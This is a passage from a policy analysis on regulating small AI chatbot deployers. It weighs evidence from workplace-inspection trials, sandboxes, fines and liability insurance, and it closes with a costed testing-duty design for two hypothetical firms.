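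Researchers in Ontario avoided that problem by randomly assigning 2,153 manufacturers with poor claims records to advice, inspection or neither. Claims fell by about 10% to 12% in all three groups, according to the Institute. The trial therefore found no benefit from either service, and it shows how much firms with bad records can improve without being singled out. The test was imperfect, though, because in the same year 22% of the firms in the advice and comparison groups were inspected for other reasons, and 22% of the firms assigned to inspection were not inspected.

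The evidence for inspection alone is stronger. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that it had not. Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. They found no sign that employers had cut jobs or lost sales. A U.S. Department of Labor review rates this evidence as moderate because Levine and colleagues had to pick the comparison workplaces themselves.

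The same three researchers later found a smaller effect in a much larger study, summarised in Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. OSHA had used a lottery to decide which of 13,251 hazardous workplaces to inspect. Serious injuries fell by about 4% at those it actually inspected, though the result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Each inspection cost OSHA about $3,400 and prevented 0.8 injuries over four years, or roughly $4,250 per injury. In *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections*, Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026) pooled many studies and estimated that the risk of injury was 25% lower at inspected workplaces. That seems too optimistic compared with the lottery study's result, since many of the pooled studies did not assign inspections at random.

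One survey suggests that inspections might change how small firms handle safety. Sinclair and Cunningham (2014), in *Safety activities in small businesses*, analysed 2002 survey responses from 722 American firms with fewer than 250 employees. The firms reported which of six safety activities they carried out, such as training new staff or having written rules. Those that reported an OSHA inspection in the previous five years averaged 3.4 activities, compared with 2.2 for the others. A past inspection predicted the number of activities about as well as firm size did.

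The survey can't show that inspections caused the difference, because OSHA tends to visit dangerous businesses, which have more reason to take precautions. The answers are also doubtful, because almost 35% of the firms reported an inspection, when fewer than 10% would be expected at OSHA's normal rate.

These studies support offering advice alongside inspection, but not replacing inspection with it. In Washington, claims at fixed sites fell by 24.7% after inspections that led to a citation and by 15.5% after those that did not. The possibility of a penalty may therefore be part of why inspections work, though sites that received citations probably also had more to fix. Very small employers are largely missing from this research. The workplaces Levine and colleagues studied had at least ten employees, the Ontario firms at least six full-time workers, and the recent Washington firms at least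 five.

Unlike OSHA, an AI regulator could inspect a firm's product without visiting anyone. An official could ask Firm A's chatbot a few thousand questions, as a customer would, for less than the cost of one factory visit. The regulator could then send the firm any dangerous answers with advice on fixing them, and repeat the test a month later. Because inspecting small deployers this way would be cheap, a regulator would have little reason to rely on advice alone.

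### Supervised trials

In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tests a new product under a plan agreed with a regulator. The EU's AI sandboxes are free for small and medium-sized enterprises. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) explains that firms that follow the authority's guidance in good faith cannot receive administrative fines for violations during the trial, but remain liable for any damage to other people. This divides the risk sensibly, although a small firm without insurance may hesitate to join.

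Sandboxes can't yet replace general duties, because hardly any firms can get into one. In May 2026 only one of the 27 EU countries, Spain, had an operating AI sandbox, and the European Parliament gives August 2027 as the new deadline for the others. Spain's sandbox received 44 applications and 11 systems completed it, according to *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service. The technical guides it produced may be more useful than the trials, since thousands of firms can use a guide. The draft EU rules also admit only systems not yet on the market, so Firm A could not join after launching its chatbot.

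The evidence that sandboxes work is mostly about business success. Firms that completed testing in the UK financial regulator's sandbox received 6.6 times as much investment, according to the Future of Life Institute's site artificialintelligenceact.eu. But the regulator chooses which firms to admit, and investors may have preferred those firms anyway. The figure also doesn't measure whether customers came to less harm. On 4 December 2026, EU governments agreed on common principles for sandboxes, which call for ways to stop harmful experiments and for guidance on evaluating results, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). Counting harmful incidents during and after each trial would be a good start to that evaluation.

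New firms seem to want this kind of help. The FCA's *What we're learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026) reports that 92% of the firms using the British regulator's sandbox and advice service were first-time users, and that 37% of applications involved AI. Start-ups value mentoring and expert advice most, according to the Datasphere Initiative's *Bridging governance and growth*. Regulators could provide much of that without a sandbox. The Initiative's *AI Sandboxes and the Private Sector* (2026) adds that it is often hard to get products to real customers after a trial ends, especially in another country.

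### Fines and insurance

Fines that scale with turnover are enough to enforce cheap duties but not expensive ones. If Firm A earns 50 cents a conversation, its maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $45,000. If the regulator catches one offender in twenty each year, the expected fine is $2,250, slightly more than the $2,000 cost of the shared test but far less than the $60,000 cost of the check. Even if the regulator caught every offender, Firm A would still save $15,000 by skipping the check. An order to take the chatbot offline until the firm had run the check would be a stronger incentive, because each month offline would cost $125,000 in revenue.

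Compulsory insurance would help with judgment-proof firms, as the Texas bonding rule did in the oil industry. Insurers could also reward deployers for testing their models by charging them less.

The premium discount for running the check depends on how many victims make successful claims. Firm A's chatbot causes 15 expected cases of harm a year, at $50,000 each. If one victim in five recovers the full loss, an insurer expects to pay $150,000 a year. The $60,000 check prevents 40% of the harm, so the insurer could cut the premium by up to $60,000 without losing money, just enough to cover the check. If fewer victims recover their losses, the discount won't cover it, even though the check prevents $300,000 of harm. Many victims will probably never claim, so insurance would have to supplement a testing duty rather than replace it.

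Insurers also have to be willing to sell the cover, and many are adding AI exclusions instead. *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026) reports that standard forms excluding generative AI from general liability policies have been available in the United States since January 2026. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) counted 2,369 records of such exclusions in force by August and found no replacement cover from a state-licensed ("admitted") insurer.

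Insurers are starting to offer some cover. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports that in November the insurer Cowbell announced a separate AI liability policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents to act on their behalf. But few such policies exist, so if the law required insurance today, a handful of insurers with almost no claims data would in effect decide which small deployers could operate. Lawmakers could begin with the most dangerous uses and let firms post a bond instead of buying insurance.

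### What interest groups have proposed

Small-business groups mostly ask for simpler rules and help following them. Besides templates, ACT wants workable entry conditions for sandboxes and a clearer explanation of how the AI Act fits with other EU laws. In the United States, members of a small-business council lobbied Congress in October for one national framework instead of 50 state ones, and for policies that keep AI accessible to small firms. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Small Businesses Take AI Wins to Capitol Hill* (2026) doesn't specify what duties that framework should contain. Most of its examples are office tasks that hardly need a safety law, such as turning a scanned document into a spreadsheet. But one manufacturer also uses AI in recruitment, and its applicants would lose protection if a national law replaced Colorado's without any duties for deployers.

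Groups on the other side have concentrated on stopping exemptions. The SANDBOX Act, a bill in Congress, would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules. *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026), from the think tank Center for American Progress, calls it "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". The consumer group Public Citizen also opposed the bill. These waivers are very different from the EU's sandboxes, where firms work towards meeting the rules. British child protection groups have come closer to proposing a design by asking for stricter duties on high-risk online platforms of any size.

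Neither side seems to have published a detailed scheme for small deployers, but their demands are more compatible than they sound. Free test questions and a one-page form would meet much of what ACT asks for, and a small firm with a dangerous product would still have to make it safe.

### A combined design for Firm A and Firm B

A law could combine these measures. The supplier would test the base model and charge deployers about 1 cent per conversation. Each deployer would run the shared test twice a year and refer suspected overdoses to a pharmacist. These referrals would prevent harm in addition to that counted in the general figures. A deployer with more than 2.4 million conversations a year would also run its own full check. Every firm would tell users that they are talking to a machine, report serious harm and fill in the one-page form.

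| Duty | Firm A, yearly cost | Firm B, yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the supplier's check | $30,000 | $1,000 |
| Shared test, twice | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Pharmacist's review of overdose questions | $150,000 | $5,000 |
| Own full check | $60,000 | Not required |
| Total | $242,000 | $8,000 |
| Cost per conversation | 8 cents | 8 cents |

The two firms pay the same per conversation partly by chance, since other assumptions would give different figures. But this pattern is desirable if duties are based on use.

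Firm A would have reason to complain. If it charges 50 cents a conversation, its bill is 16% of its revenue, and it would need more than one pharmacist for the overdose reviews. It could raise its price to 58 cents, or send overdose questions to a helpline, which would cut the bill to $92,000. If the chatbot were free, the firm would need another source of money or have to limit its traffic.

The design still needs a lower threshold. The shared test costs $2,000 and prevents 2.5 cents of harm per conversation, so it breaks even at 80,000 conversations a year. Firm B is just above that. A hobbyist with 10,000 conversations could reasonably skip the test, while still warning users, sending overdose questions to a helpline and relying on the supplier's check. Staying below 80,000 would save a deployer $2,000, which gives it much less reason to turn users away than a saving of $60,000 would.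 The larger jump at 2.4 million conversations remains, but the law could phase it in.

A deployer that downloads untested weights would need stricter treatment, because no supplier's check would have reduced the harm. If the deployer ran only the shared test, the full check would prevent another 7.5 cents of harm per conversation and break even at 800,000 conversations instead of 2.4 million. Such a firm's traffic is also the hardest to verify. The regulator could still test its chatbot remotely, but only if it knew the chatbot existed, so even the smallest deployer should have to register.
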